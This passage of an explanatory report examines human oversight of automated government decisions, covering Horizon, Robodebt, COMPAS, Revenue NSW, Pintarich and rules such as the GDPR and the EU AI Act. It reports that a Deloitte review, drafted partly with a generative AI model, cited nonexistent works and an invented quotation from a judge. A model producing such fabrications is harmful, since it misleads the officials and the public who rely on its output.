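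The presumption is harmless when both sides can inspect the machine, but it was disastrous for subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran local Post Office branches. The Post Office used Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office often prosecuted the subpostmaster for theft or false accounting. To rebut the presumption, the accused needed evidence of faults in Horizon, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of it.

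Prosecutors across the UK obtained more than 900 convictions in cases involving Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software. The Post Office itself brought most of these cases. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could make branch accounts show shortfalls that didn't exist. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, after finding that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon properly or disclose what it knew about the faults. In 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing hundreds more.

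Judges' attitudes were only part of the problem, because even a judge who distrusted computers had to start from the presumption that the computer was working properly. But English courts had more freedom than the Australian home-care assessors. Judges could order the prosecution to disclose fault records, and they were less likely to do so if they took Horizon's reliability for granted.

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on reforming the presumption that computers work correctly, which still applied in criminal courts at the time. The main difficulty is deciding what any new rule should cover. Requiring an expert to confirm that the phone behind every text message worked correctly would delay thousands of trials and rarely help anyone. Expert evidence is easier to justify when an accounting system's output is the main evidence that a crime took place, especially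 if the prosecutor owns the system.

### Where scrutiny stopped

*Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (Busuioc, 2020) applies political scientist Mark Bovens's three-stage model of accountability to public-sector algorithms. First, an agency reports what it did. It then has to explain and justify its conduct, and the oversight body can ask questions. Finally, the body passes judgment, and the agency may face consequences, such as being sanctioned or having to compensate people. The table shows how far each body got in the cases above.

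| Oversight body | Information | Explanation | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Ombudsman, 2017 | Obtained the conflicting legal advice after asking twice | Let the department explain the conflict away | Recommended improvements while averaging continued |
| Australian tribunal, 2017 | Saw how the department calculated one person's debt | Rejected averaging as proof | Changed the outcome for that person only |
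| Dutch Council of State, until 2019 | Saw parents' receipts but generally not how the authority chose whom to investigate | Accepted the all-or-nothing reading | Upheld repayment of the whole benefit |
| English criminal courts in Horizon cases | Often lacked the fault records | Presumed that the computer worked | Convicted subpostmasters |

Busuioc is most concerned about failures at the first two stages. Some machine learning models are too complex for even their designers to follow, and companies can keep simpler ones secret. In one case she cites, a Wisconsin court sentenced a man to six years in prison after considering his score from a commercial risk tool called COMPAS. The company that makes COMPAS hadn't told the court or the defendant how it calculated the score, but the state's supreme court ruled that using it hadn't violated his rights. COMPAS uses 137 pieces of information,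 yet researchers have matched its performance with models that use two or three, so the court might not have needed a secret method.

She recommends that governments prefer models people can understand, particularly for high-stakes decisions. This is good advice, but Robodebt suggests it won't solve the problem on its own. Robodebt's method was about as simple as an algorithm can be, yet it ran for years while lawyers, ministers and an ombudsman had the chance to examine it. A transparent method helps only if someone with the authority to stop it asks whether it's right.

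Busuioc also argues that scrutiny must cover both the algorithm's output and what officials do with it. An oversight body could easily confirm that the invented agency's tool compares two earnings figures correctly without learning that officials don't open the payslips. It could also find that officials open every payslip but miss that the agency had told them to apply the wrong rule.

### Oversight bodies that use AI themselves

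Oversight bodies have started to use AI in their own work, which gives them the same problem as the agencies they supervise. Brazil's federal audit court has a tool called Alice, which searches tender notices and other procurement documents for signs of irregularity and alerts auditors. This lets a small team cover far more contracts than it could read, but it could make auditors less likely to look at contracts that Alice hasn't flagged, much as DWP's staff rarely see the fraudulent requests that its advances model misses.

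In a submission to a parliamentary inquiry into public-sector AI, the Commonwealth Ombudsman said his office was evaluating a trial of machine learning to help allocate complaints. This may be low-risk office administration, but complaints are also how an ombudsman discovers a faulty system, as happened with Robodebt. A tool that learns to sort complaints from past examples may split the first hundred about a new problem among old categories such as "debt", "website" and "delay", so that no single investigator sees the pattern. The office could guard against this by having someone read a random selection from every category each week.

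Governments also pay consultants for assurance. In 2025 Australia's employment department published a Deloitte review of the Targeted Compliance Framework, an automated system for penalising jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. The review cost about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, an academic, noticed that it cited works that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from the judge in Amato's Robodebt case. In October the department published a corrected version, which disclosed that the consultants had used a generative AI model. Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee, and the department maintained that the substance of the review and its recommendations hadn't changed.

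That may be true, since a conclusion can be sound even if a source cited for it is wrong. But the false references show that neither Deloitte nor the department properly checked the sources before publication, though looking up a citation takes a few minutes. They also leave readers unsure how much of the remaining analysis anyone verified. The public relied on the department, which relied on Deloitte, which had relied in part on a language model. Someone with no official role was the first to catch the errors.

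Consultants have another weakness as overseers, because the client can decide what to do with their work. Human Services hired PricewaterhouseCoopers in early 2017 to examine the problems with Robodebt, and the firm had nearly finished its report by June. The royal commission found that the head of the department decided the firm shouldn't finalise or deliver the report, because it would have damaged the department's reputation and her own. A department would find it much harder to suppress the findings of an auditor with a duty to report to parliament.

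### When deference is reasonable

Oversight bodies have reasonable grounds for accepting much of what agencies tell them. An agency with thousands of staff knows its systems better than an ombudsman's office can. Checking everything would duplicate the agency's work and leave time for very few investigations. Courts also have constitutional reasons to leave policy choices to elected governments. Most public servants answer questions honestly, so treating them all as suspects would be unfair and slow.

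An oversight body can check an agency's most important claims without checking them all. Suppose an ombudsman runs 50 investigations a year, each involving 20 factual claims by an agency, and verifying a claim takes half a day. Verifying all 1,000 claims would take 500 working days, while verifying only the most important one in each investigation would take 25. In the Robodebt investigation, the most important claim was that Human Services had changed the scheme since lawyers at Social Services objected to it. To test that claim, the Ombudsman's office needed the 2014 instructions and a description of the scheme as it actually ran.

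Deference is hard to justify when the body already holds evidence that contradicts the agency. Whether it is justified also depends on who gives the assurance. In 2018 a new head of Human Services asked her chief lawyer whether the department had made a mistake in a case it had lost at the tribunal. A department head might expect a frank answer from someone in that role. The lawyer said it hadn't, and the royal commission thought it reasonable for her to rely on this so early in the job. It was more critical of the head of Social Services, who, without asking his own lawyers, had assured the Ombudsman that the whole scheme was lawful.

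Agencies' experience is also a poor reason to defer to them about the law, because it can show that a method is workable but can't make it legal. In his submission on AI, the Ombudsman described agencies that had adopted a convenient interpretation and kept it until it became "we've always done it this way". Human Services officials had defended income averaging as a longstanding practice.

The Ombudsman's office has since become more willing to reach its own view. In 2023 it found that income apportionment, a different way of calculating benefits, had been unlawful and had affected about 108,000 debts. Its 2026 report on the home-care algorithm challenged the department's understanding of its own legislation.

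When an oversight body relies on an agency's word, it should say so in its report. A sentence such as "we did not determine whether income averaging is lawful" would have made Glenn's report much harder to use in Robodebt's defence. A briefing given to a minister who took over Human Services in December 2017 attributed conclusions to the report that, according to the royal commission, were not in it. The misunderstanding persisted after the scheme ended. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission's summary of events still stated that the Ombudsman had "determined" that Robodebt was operating consistently with legislative requirements.

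## Whether uncritical reliance on a tool makes a decision unlawful

An official who confirms a debt without opening the payslip may have acted unlawfully, even if the claimant owes the money. In judicial review, courts look at how officials reach decisions, and an official whose job is to judge something must actually judge it. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, identify several existing rules that could apply to automation bias, but note that courts had not yet used them that way. Some data protection and AI statutes also require a human reviewer, but the older rules apply even without such a statute.

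### Fettering and improper delegation

Officials fetter their discretion when they let a rule, policy or tool settle a matter that they had the power to judge case by case. But having a policy is lawful. In the British Oxygen case, the UK government could give companies grants towards equipment, but its policy was to refuse them for any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each, and got nothing for them. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, upheld the policy, ruling that officials could apply it as long as they remained willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

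Improper delegation means letting someone without legal authority make the decision. In the Lavender case, the housing minister refused a company permission to dig gravel from farmland because the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because the housing minister had in effect let his colleague decide.

In their 2024 guide, Zerilli and colleagues argue that uncritical reliance on an algorithm probably breaches these principles. Parliament gave the power to a person, the law requires that person to use their own judgement, and someone who adopts an output without thinking hasn't done so. They describe reliance on an agency's own algorithm as fettering, and reliance on an outside developer's software as improper delegation. This distinction seems unhelpful, because an official who clicks "confirm" does the same thing whoever wrote the tool. Delegation is a better description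 when a contractor chose the rule and nobody at the agency knows what it is.

The guide also looks at six countries, including Australia, Germany and the United States. Procedural fairness problems caused by automation bias hadn't become a major legal concern in any of them, though the guide predicts more litigation over public-sector algorithms.

### How far the argument goes

Huggins, in *Addressing Disconnection*, lists two dozen Australian federal laws that let a computer make decisions on behalf of the responsible official, including one on social security. Under such a law, a claimant can't object merely that nobody thought about the case, but can still object that the software applied the wrong rule, as it did in Robodebt. Without such a law, the agency's legal position is weaker. Officials can usually exercise a minister's powers on the minister's behalf, but Sales warns agencies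 not to assume that software can too.

The law also doesn't require every decision to involve discretion. At the invented benefits agency, whether a claimant was overpaid is a question of fact, so there is no discretion to fetter. If the official gets it wrong, the claimant can appeal on the ordinary ground that they don't owe the money. But suppose the official may also waive a debt that would cause hardship. The screen offers only "confirm" and "cancel", and an official who never considers a waiver for that reason has let the software remove a choice that the law gave them. A fettering argument is unlikely to help the clients of Australia's home-care assessors, because the law gives those assessors no power to choose a different funding level.

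The weakest part of the argument is the claim that adopting an output isn't judgement. Officials have always relied on doctors, valuers and engineers, and courts accept this if the adviser doesn't dictate the decision. An official might sensibly choose to follow a tool with a good record unless something in the file points the other way. Sales thinks a decision made with ADM could be lawful if the official can show that their oversight was more than token, that they had the authority and competence to change the decision, and that they considered all the relevant data. The last condition is demanding. An official who reads only the banner fails it, and a careful one who skips one payslip out of twelve might fail it too.

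Other grounds of review fit an inattentive official better than fettering does. Kazim and Tomlinson suggest that over-reliance could breach the duty to make reasonable enquiries, or lead an official to ignore relevant considerations. An official who uses a score for a purpose it wasn't designed for may be taking an irrelevant consideration into account. At the invented agency, these grounds would require different evidence.

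| What the official did | Likely ground of challenge | Evidence the claimant would need |
|---|---|---|
| Never opened the payslip | Inadequate enquiries, or ignoring relevant evidence | A payslip on file that the decision doesn't account for |
| Thought the debt was wrong but deferred to the tool | Fettering | A note or testimony about what the official thought |
| Obeyed an instruction never to depart from the tool | Fettering | The instruction |
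| Treated a fraud risk score as proof of fraud | Relying on an irrelevant consideration | A description of what the score measures |

An official's private doubts would be the hardest of these to prove, since few people record that they disagreed with a decision they signed.

Huggins doubts that the legal rule against bias would remedy automation bias. The rule applies to decision-makers who have prejudged a case, or who might appear to have done so, and an official who trusts software too much usually has nothing against the claimant.

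Proving that nobody checked may not be enough to win. English courts must usually refuse a remedy if the result would very probably have been much the same without the error. A claimant who owes the money would therefore gain little from showing that the official never opened the file.

English law on these questions may become clearer, because the Law Commission added public-sector ADM to its law reform programme in 2025. But the Commission can only make recommendations, and Sales points out that Parliament may not find time to legislate. He expects judges to adapt the existing rules case by case in the meantime.

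### A letter that its sender hadn't read

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), judges of the Federal Court of Australia disagreed about how much thought a decision needs. Joseph Pintarich owed about A$1.16 million in tax, including roughly A$335,000 in interest, and asked the tax office to waive the interest. The official handling his request typed some details into a template for bulk letters, and the system sent out a letter that the official hadn't read. In it, the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43, "inclusive of" estimated interest, which was about A$318,000 less than the full debt. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed money from his bank and paid on time. The tax office later said it had sent the letter by mistake, and in 2016 it waived only part of the interest.

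All three judges agreed that the natural reading of the letter was that this payment would clear the debt. But two of them held that the tax office had never decided to waive the interest. They reasoned that a decision generally requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, and that the official hadn't reached a conclusion about the interest. He had wrongly believed he lacked the authority to waive so much. The High Court, Australia's highest court, refused to hear a further appeal.

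The third judge, Justice Kerr, objected that an agency could now disown its letters by pointing to what an official had really been thinking. He compared the case to one in which an official dictates a letter, gets back a version with a mistake, and signs it without checking. He would have asked whether the official was doing his normal job and whether people outside the agency would take the letter for a decision. He also thought the expectation that a decision involves human thought was quickly becoming outdated as agencies automated more of their work. Kerr's approach seems fairer, because Pintarich couldn't have known what was in the official's mind.

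*Pintarich* doesn't establish that rubber-stamping produces no decision. The tax official hadn't concluded anything about the interest, whereas an official who clicks "confirm" has concluded, however carelessly, that the claimant owes a debt. The requirement for a mental process also helped the agency at the expense of the person who had relied on its letter. Huggins warns that the requirement could give agencies a perverse incentive to automate their discretionary decisions completely, because decisions made without human thought might then escape one of the main forms of judicial review.

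### Approval by green light

Revenue NSW, which collects unpaid fines in New South Wales, can issue garnishee orders. These require a bank to hand over money from a debtor's account, and the debtor gets no warning. According to the NSW Ombudsman's *Annexure A* (2021), the agency issued 6,905 orders in 2010-11 and more than 1.6 million in 2018-19. By then software was selecting the debtors, and every night the agency sent the major banks a file covering thousands of people. Some people who complained were living on welfare payments and had found their accounts empty.

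Under the state's Fines Act, an authorised person may make an order only if "satisfied" that the law allows enforcement against the debtor, and can choose between a garnishee order, seizing property and registering a charge on land. The Ombudsman suggested that Revenue NSW get legal advice about its system, and later learned that the agency hadn't. He then hired barristers, which the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office had failed to do when it investigated Robodebt. The barristers concluded that the automated orders from early 2016 to March 2019 were unlawful, because no authorised person had gone through the reasoning needed to be satisfied or had chosen between the enforcement options.

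In March 2019 Revenue NSW added a human step. Software checked a large batch of cases against set criteria and displayed the results as traffic lights. If every light was green, a member of staff approved the orders. The agency believed this removed any legal doubt, but the barristers disagreed. They thought that an official might lawfully consider many debtors at once, but that approving orders simply because of a green light wasn't enough. At the 2018-19 volume, the agency would issue about 6,400 orders per working day, and an official who spent ten seconds on each would need almost 18 hours a day.

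The Ombudsman later published a full report, which the NSW Government promised to act on. He concluded that the system had been unlawful until March 2019. He found that it was "wrong" for the next three years, partly because the people approving orders hadn't received complete information. *NSW's automated debt collection 'defective' years after fix* describes this as a finding of maladministration. So the system was still open to objection after a reviewer was added, but on different grounds. These are the views of barristers and an ombudsman rather than a court, and an agency elsewhere could still argue that a person who approves a batch has made every decision in it.

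### Warnings and explanations

American courts have also considered how much a decision-maker may rely on a tool. In *State v Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court upheld a six-year sentence imposed by a judge who had seen the defendant's COMPAS risk score, but it attached conditions to future use of the tool. Any pre-sentence report containing a COMPAS score must warn that the company keeps its method secret, that the tool relies on data about groups rather than individuals, that there is no validation study for Wisconsin, and that research has questioned whether the tool overstates the risk posed by minority offenders.

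The court also barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They may consider it, but must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. In a separate opinion, Chief Justice Roggensack wrote that judges could consider COMPAS but not rely on it. That distinction seems difficult to enforce. The trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. He may well have been right, but he had already seen the score when he chose the sentence.

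Early evidence from simulated trials gives some support for warning judges. But Wisconsin's warnings are general, so they can't alert a judge to a mistake in a particular defendant's score. Judges may also stop reading them after a few hundred reports.

Danielle Citron, an American law professor, had proposed a more demanding requirement in *Technological Due Process* (2008). Hearing officers, who decide disputes over benefits and similar matters, would have to explain in detail why they relied on an automated system and identify any facts or legal findings that came from it. In a dispute with the invented agency, an officer might write, "I accept the tool's earnings figure because it matches the payslips from March to June." The officer could not easily write that honestly without opening the payslips. An officer who had relied on the tool alone would have to admit it, which would give the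 claimant something to challenge. The proposal's main limitation is that it helps only people who ask for a hearing.

### Reasons given at the time and reasons given later

Citron's proposal strengthens the duty to give reasons, a more ordinary safeguard. Sales notes that the UK has no general duty to give reasons, but that statutes often impose one and courts sometimes require reasons as a matter of fairness. When an official has to give reasons, a claimant can see whether the official considered the redundancy payment. If the only reason given is that the tool identified an overpayment, the claimant also learns that the official probably checked nothing else.

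Courts are wary of reasons that an official first gives after someone has challenged a decision, because people can usually find a justification for what they have already done. Sales suggests that judges should in principle be more willing to accept later reasons for automated decisions, since a system may not be able to produce an explanation when the decision is made. He says they should still examine such reasons carefully, particularly when the official responsible for the system can't explain the output.

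This seems too generous when an agency says that an official reviewed the case. An official who hadn't opened the file before the decision could open it after the legal claim arrived, find the payslips and write an excellent explanation. Unless the agency's logs recorded when the official first opened the file, a court would struggle to tell that the checking came after the decision.

### When a language model writes the reasons

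*Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (Pasquale, 2025) reports that Nevada's employment department planned to use a Google AI service to help decide disputes over unemployment benefits. The model would use hearing transcripts and evidence to recommend an outcome and supply its own analysis. An official called a referee would then sign or revise the ruling. The department hoped to cut the time for each ruling from three hours to five minutes.

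An hour-long hearing produces a transcript of perhaps 9,000 words, which takes at least half an hour to read. A referee who had conducted the hearing would remember much of it, but five minutes would leave almost no time to compare the model's account with the documents.

A detailed, coherent explanation used to be fairly good evidence that its author had thought about the case, because writing one took work. An official can now generate one in seconds without reading the file. Machine-written reasons still help a claimant find mistakes. Pasquale cites two US federal judges whose staff used generative AI to draft orders that misquoted state law and attributed invented quotations to defendants. Parties can easily catch errors like these because they know what they said. A plausible paragraph about why a witness wasn't believable is much harder to challenge, even if no person assessed the witness.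 Experts warned that a Nevada court can't replace the referee's judgement with its own, so an appeal there might not help.

Pasquale argues that courts should require decision-makers to actually think through their decisions. He relies on *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about a minister who had to consider people's submissions on a site that Indigenous women regarded as sacred, but read a summary instead. The court held that he had to know what the submissions contained, and Justice Kiefel wrote that a "mere summary of them cannot suffice". In *Carrascalao*, a later immigration case, the court found that the minister could not have properly considered more than 700 pages of papers in the 43 minutes available to him.

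A referee who signs after reading only the model's analysis looks a lot like the minister in *Tickner*. But the statute in that case required the minister to consider the submissions personally, and a benefits law may allow more delegation. Pasquale also objects that a language model only predicts words and can't appreciate a claimant's situation as a person can. This objection matters less to the legal argument than he implies, because a human adviser's summary was also inadequate in *Tickner*.

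If Nevada's referees recorded the outcome and their main reasons before the model drafted anything, a court could at least see what they thought at the time.

### What a court sees in a single case

Claimants can often win without proving automation bias. Kazim and Tomlinson explain that if an official overlooked relevant evidence, the court may be able to rule on that failure without asking what caused it. The claimant gets a new decision, but the agency doesn't learn whether its other officials are reviewing the evidence.

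One mistake is also poor evidence that officials are generally complacent. Suppose 400 of the invented agency's 10,000 flags are wrong. Attentive officials who catch 90% of them will let through 40 wrong debts, while complacent officials who catch 10% will let through 360. Either group will eventually send a wrong debt to someone who sues, and the court will see the same banner, the same payslip and the same click on "confirm".

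Kazim and Tomlinson expect automation bias to be more visible in data on many decisions, for example if every case that a tool marks as high risk ends in a refusal. But an agency may not collect such data in enough detail, or may not publish it. Claimants also have little time to look for it, because the normal limit for seeking judicial review in England is three months, and many won't know to look. Information Age reported Miller as saying that the people who complained about Revenue NSW "didn't even know about" the automation.

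Even a claimant who obtained the figures would find it hard to challenge the whole system. Sales describes a 2021 Supreme Court ruling under which judges ask whether a policy can operate lawfully, or whether it will clearly lead to unlawful treatment in a material and identifiable number of cases. An agency that tells officials to read every file has a policy that can operate lawfully, even if none of them follow it. The Supreme Court was also reluctant to have judges use statistics to decide whether a system creates too great a risk of unfairness.

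The Administrative Court, which hears these cases in England, has no formal process for examining all claims involving one algorithm together. Sales suggests using pilot cases or group litigation, and sometimes requiring the agency to explain how its system works and what results it produces. Huggins adds that until a real dispute arises, federal courts in Australia can't advise an agency on whether its software interprets the law correctly.

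The NSW Ombudsman had more freedom than a court. His office received a growing number of complaints about emptied bank accounts and could ask how Revenue NSW had come to issue so many orders. A judge hearing one of those complaints as a legal claim would mainly have had to decide whether the order against that debtor was valid.

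## Rules that require a human reviewer, and whether they work

The principles of judicial review are much older than the software they now apply to, and none of them defines the job of a human reviewer. Newer laws require a person to take part in certain automated decisions. An effective reviewer needs the authority to change an output, the competence to judge it, enough time to read the evidence and an attitude that accepts the tool may be wrong. Legislators have found it much easier to write authority and competence into law than time and attitude, and they rarely require agencies to show that their reviewers catch mistakes.

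### Decisions made "solely" by software

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), treats this as a ban in principle, so an agency can break the rule even if nobody objects. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case, the court also set out the exceptions. An organisation may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards.

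Public agencies will mostly need the third exception. The safeguards must at least allow people to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and challenge the decision. A parliament could therefore let a benefits agency send debt letters without prior review, as long as claimants could get a person to look at the debt afterwards.

Regulators reject a literal reading of "solely" in Article 22, which would let an agency escape the rule by having somebody click "confirm". Ben Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, quotes guidance from Europe's data protection authorities that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". He finds that documents of this kind require reviewers to be able to disagree with the tool, to understand how it works and to consider all the relevant information. These requirements cover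 authority, competence and attitude, but not the time reviewers need to read a file before they can consider it.

Some guidance adds that if people agree with an algorithm too often, their decisions should count as solely automated. This is a poor test, because a perfect reviewer would also agree with an accurate tool nearly every time. An official worried about agreeing too often could lower their agreement rate by cancelling debts that claimants really owed.

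### Scores that settle the decision

The SCHUFA case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held. SCHUFA gave her her score and outlined its method, but claimed trade secrecy over the factors it used and their weights. It also argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

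The CJEU disagreed, holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the organisation receiving the score "draws strongly" on it. A German court had found that banks refused loans to consumers with insufficient scores "in almost all cases". A narrower reading of Article 22 would have left OQ with nobody to explain the score, because SCHUFA wouldn't have had to and the lender generally wouldn't have known how SCHUFA calculated it.

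If officials at the invented agency confirmed 98% of flags, a claimant could argue that the flag was the real decision and the officials' confirmation was a formality. This argument would be weaker than OQ's, because the same agency runs the tool and makes the decision, so it can't blame another organisation for the lack of an explanation. The ruling in OQ's case also relied on the German court's findings about lenders' behaviour (Verfassungsblog, 2023), so a claimant would need similar evidence about the agency's officials.

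Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, read the ruling broadly to mean that a decision can count as automated if the software's output was decisive, even if the person responsible has real power to decide otherwise. The ban would then cover many decisions by complacent reviewers. But the CJEU didn't examine how bank staff had handled loan applications, so it is unclear what a bank or an agency could show in its defence. One good defence would be DWP's practice of hiding the risk rating from the staff who review requests for advances, since they can't draw strongly on a score they don't see.

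### The Uber fine

The clearest breaches of Article 22 involve no reviewer. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over decisions made between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software had automatically suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* traces the investigation to complaints from 171 French drivers. The authority found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about the automation and, according to Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers*, that no human had been meaningfully involved in the decisions.

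Uber has appealed. It told the Associated Press that it had discontinued the policies years ago and that its safeguards now include human review. The authority accepts that the violations have stopped.

The fine gives other organisations a strong incentive to add a reviewer, but little guidance on what the reviewer must do. A harder case would be a company whose staff spent 20 seconds on each suspension and approved nearly all of them. Laux and Ruschemeier consider it almost impossible for an outsider to prove whether a human really made a decision, so the GDPR's requirement that organisations demonstrate their own compliance should help in such a case.

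### Britain's move to safeguards

On 5 February 2026, the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the country's version of Article 22. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The word "meaningful" previously appeared in guidance and is now in statute, but it still needs explaining. The Act also makes it easier to fully automate decisions. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, as describing a shift from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". People must be able to find out about a significant automated decision, comment on it, contest it and get a person to intervene.

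On 31 March 2026, the ICO opened a consultation on draft guidance. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the older guidance will be withdrawn once the new version is final. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean for AI recruitment* says a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change the outcome. The official at the invented agency meets both conditions even if they never open a file.

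Organisations already struggle with the existing standard. The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about recruitment software and found that they often relied on it without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. This was a small group of private employers, so the finding is weak evidence about government. But the ICO's (2026) draft impact assessment for the new guidance also refers to evidence of inconsistent practice.

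The British approach could make agencies more honest, because an agency that can lawfully admit its decisions are automated has less reason to pay someone to click "confirm". Review on request can also correct more mistakes than a complacent review of every decision. Suppose the invented agency sends out 10,000 debts, of which 400 are wrong. If reviewers look at every debt but catch only 20% of the errors, they will correct 80. If instead 30% of the people with wrong debts ask for a review, and a careful official handles each request, the agency will correct 120.

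The main drawback of review on request is that it leaves people out. Green argues that a right to human intervention after the decision puts the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom don't know about the right or can't use it. In the Robodebt trial, most people didn't respond when the department tried to contact them. If few people respond, or if those who don't are mostly ill or badly housed, even a perfect review on request will miss many of those who most need it.

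### The EU AI Act and automation bias

The EU's AI Act deals with the reviewer's attitude more directly. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must also enable those people "to remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, which the Act calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly.

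Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training, and authority, as well as the necessary support". Support could reasonably include enough time, though the Act doesn't set a minimum. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and, in some cases, 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

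The explicit duty to address automation bias falls on providers, but many causes of that bias are outside their control. A software company can redesign a misleading banner, but it can't stop a benefits agency from telling officials to close 45 flags a day. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the two articles should be read together, so that deployers must also address the causes of bias they control. This reading is sensible but not explicit in the text, and an agency could dispute it.

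These duties won't apply to some tools. Software that only compares two earnings figures may not meet the Act's definition of AI, and Robodebt's division by 26 probably wouldn't either. The Act also exempts some systems in sensitive fields if they pose no significant risk, which providers assess themselves before putting a system on the market. One exemption covers certain systems that aren't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that a tool can influence people whatever its makers intended, as happened with the pathologists who abandoned correct estimates.

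### Awareness is easier to require than unbiased judgement

An agency can prove that it warned its officials about automation bias by producing the slides and the attendance list, but it is much harder to prove that an official wasn't biased when making a particular decision. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that psychologists usually need to study many decisions, and often run an experiment, to establish a bias, whereas a legal case may concern only one decision. If an official confirmed a debt despite a payslip showing redundancy pay, a court might conclude that they over-relied on the tool, though they could have made the same mistake because they were tired or had forgotten a rule.

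To call a decision biased, a court also needs some idea of what an unbiased official would have decided. With a benefit debt, the payslip may settle this. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow a less clear example from hiring. A provider announces that its software should select women at a rate at least 80% of that for men. The software invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's standard. But a reviewer might reasonably think the numbers are too small to prove much, since inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. If the reviewer approves the list, it is hard to tell whether they trusted the software too much or judged weak evidence fairly.

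A law that requires only awareness may therefore lead to nothing more than a warning. Laux and Ruschemeier expect some providers to treat Article 14 as a duty to add a notice. They reject this interpretation because the Act requires oversight to be effective, so a provider should have to check whether its measures work. They also suggest that automation bias, when it occurs, could be evidence of a breach. That seems too strict if it means a single lapse, because the best available measures reduce over-reliance without eliminating it. A pattern of lapses would be much better evidence.

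For now, they think expert testimony is the most practical form of proof. A psychologist could examine the instructions officials received and the times of their decisions. If an official had confirmed 40 debts in 15 minutes, the expert could doubt that anyone had checked them without knowing what the official was thinking.

Laux and Ruschemeier recommend that the technical standards for the Act refer to the latest research on automation bias. Running an experiment on each oversight process might be best, but they doubt that European institutions would require anything so expensive for every high-risk system. A checklist approved by psychologists would cost less. It could also include changes such as lighter workloads, which help people check properly even if they don't become more aware of their biases.

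Article 14 is also one-sided because it mentions the risk of trusting a system too much but not the risk of trusting it too little. A provider trying to avoid a fine might therefore encourage reviewers to reject more outputs. That might help claimants with disputed debts, but a child welfare hotline worker who rejected a correct warning could leave a child in danger.

### What other rules add

Green found two other models outside the EU. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, as it stood in 2021, required federal agencies to include points for human intervention in decisions with a high or very high impact, and specified that "the final decision must be made by a human". Washington State's 2020 law on facial recognition instead required "meaningful human review" of high-impact decisions.

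One way to compare the rules is to imagine an official who has the power to reject the tool's output but always clicks "confirm" without checking.

| Rule | What it mainly regulates | Could this official's agency comply? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Whether a person takes part | Not if the regulator considers the review a token gesture |
| UK rules since February 2026 | Whether a person's part is meaningful | Probably, if it treats the decisions as automated and provides the safeguards |
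| EU AI Act | The reviewer's competence, training, authority and awareness of bias | Possibly, if it trained the official and the provider supplied a warning |
| Canada's directive, 2021 wording | Who makes the final decision | Yes, on the wording quoted above |
| Washington State's facial recognition law | Whether the review is meaningful | Only if "meaningful" includes reviews like this one |

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that meeting the AI Act's oversight requirements doesn't settle whether a decision is automated under the GDPR. An agency could train its officials, warn them about automation bias and give them full authority, and still make decisions that depend almost entirely on a score.

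### What reviewers need in practice

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has a stricter view of meaningful review. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines oversight as meaningful when a person's active involvement improves the quality of decisions, so an official who has full powers but never uses them would not qualify. The paper offers no legal interpretation.

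The EDPS adopts four conditions from research by Sterz and colleagues. Reviewers must be able to intervene, have the information they need, have real freedom to override the system, and have "fitting intentions", meaning that they try to prevent harm and consider the people affected. The EDPS recognises that reviewers' intentions depend partly on their employers. In the European Commission's study of hiring and lending professionals, for example, participants tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

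A national rule allowed clerks in Poland's job centres to change the software's profiles, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or even prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above. The rule couldn't help much in those offices. Clerks also had heavy workloads and lacked clear guidance on when to intervene.

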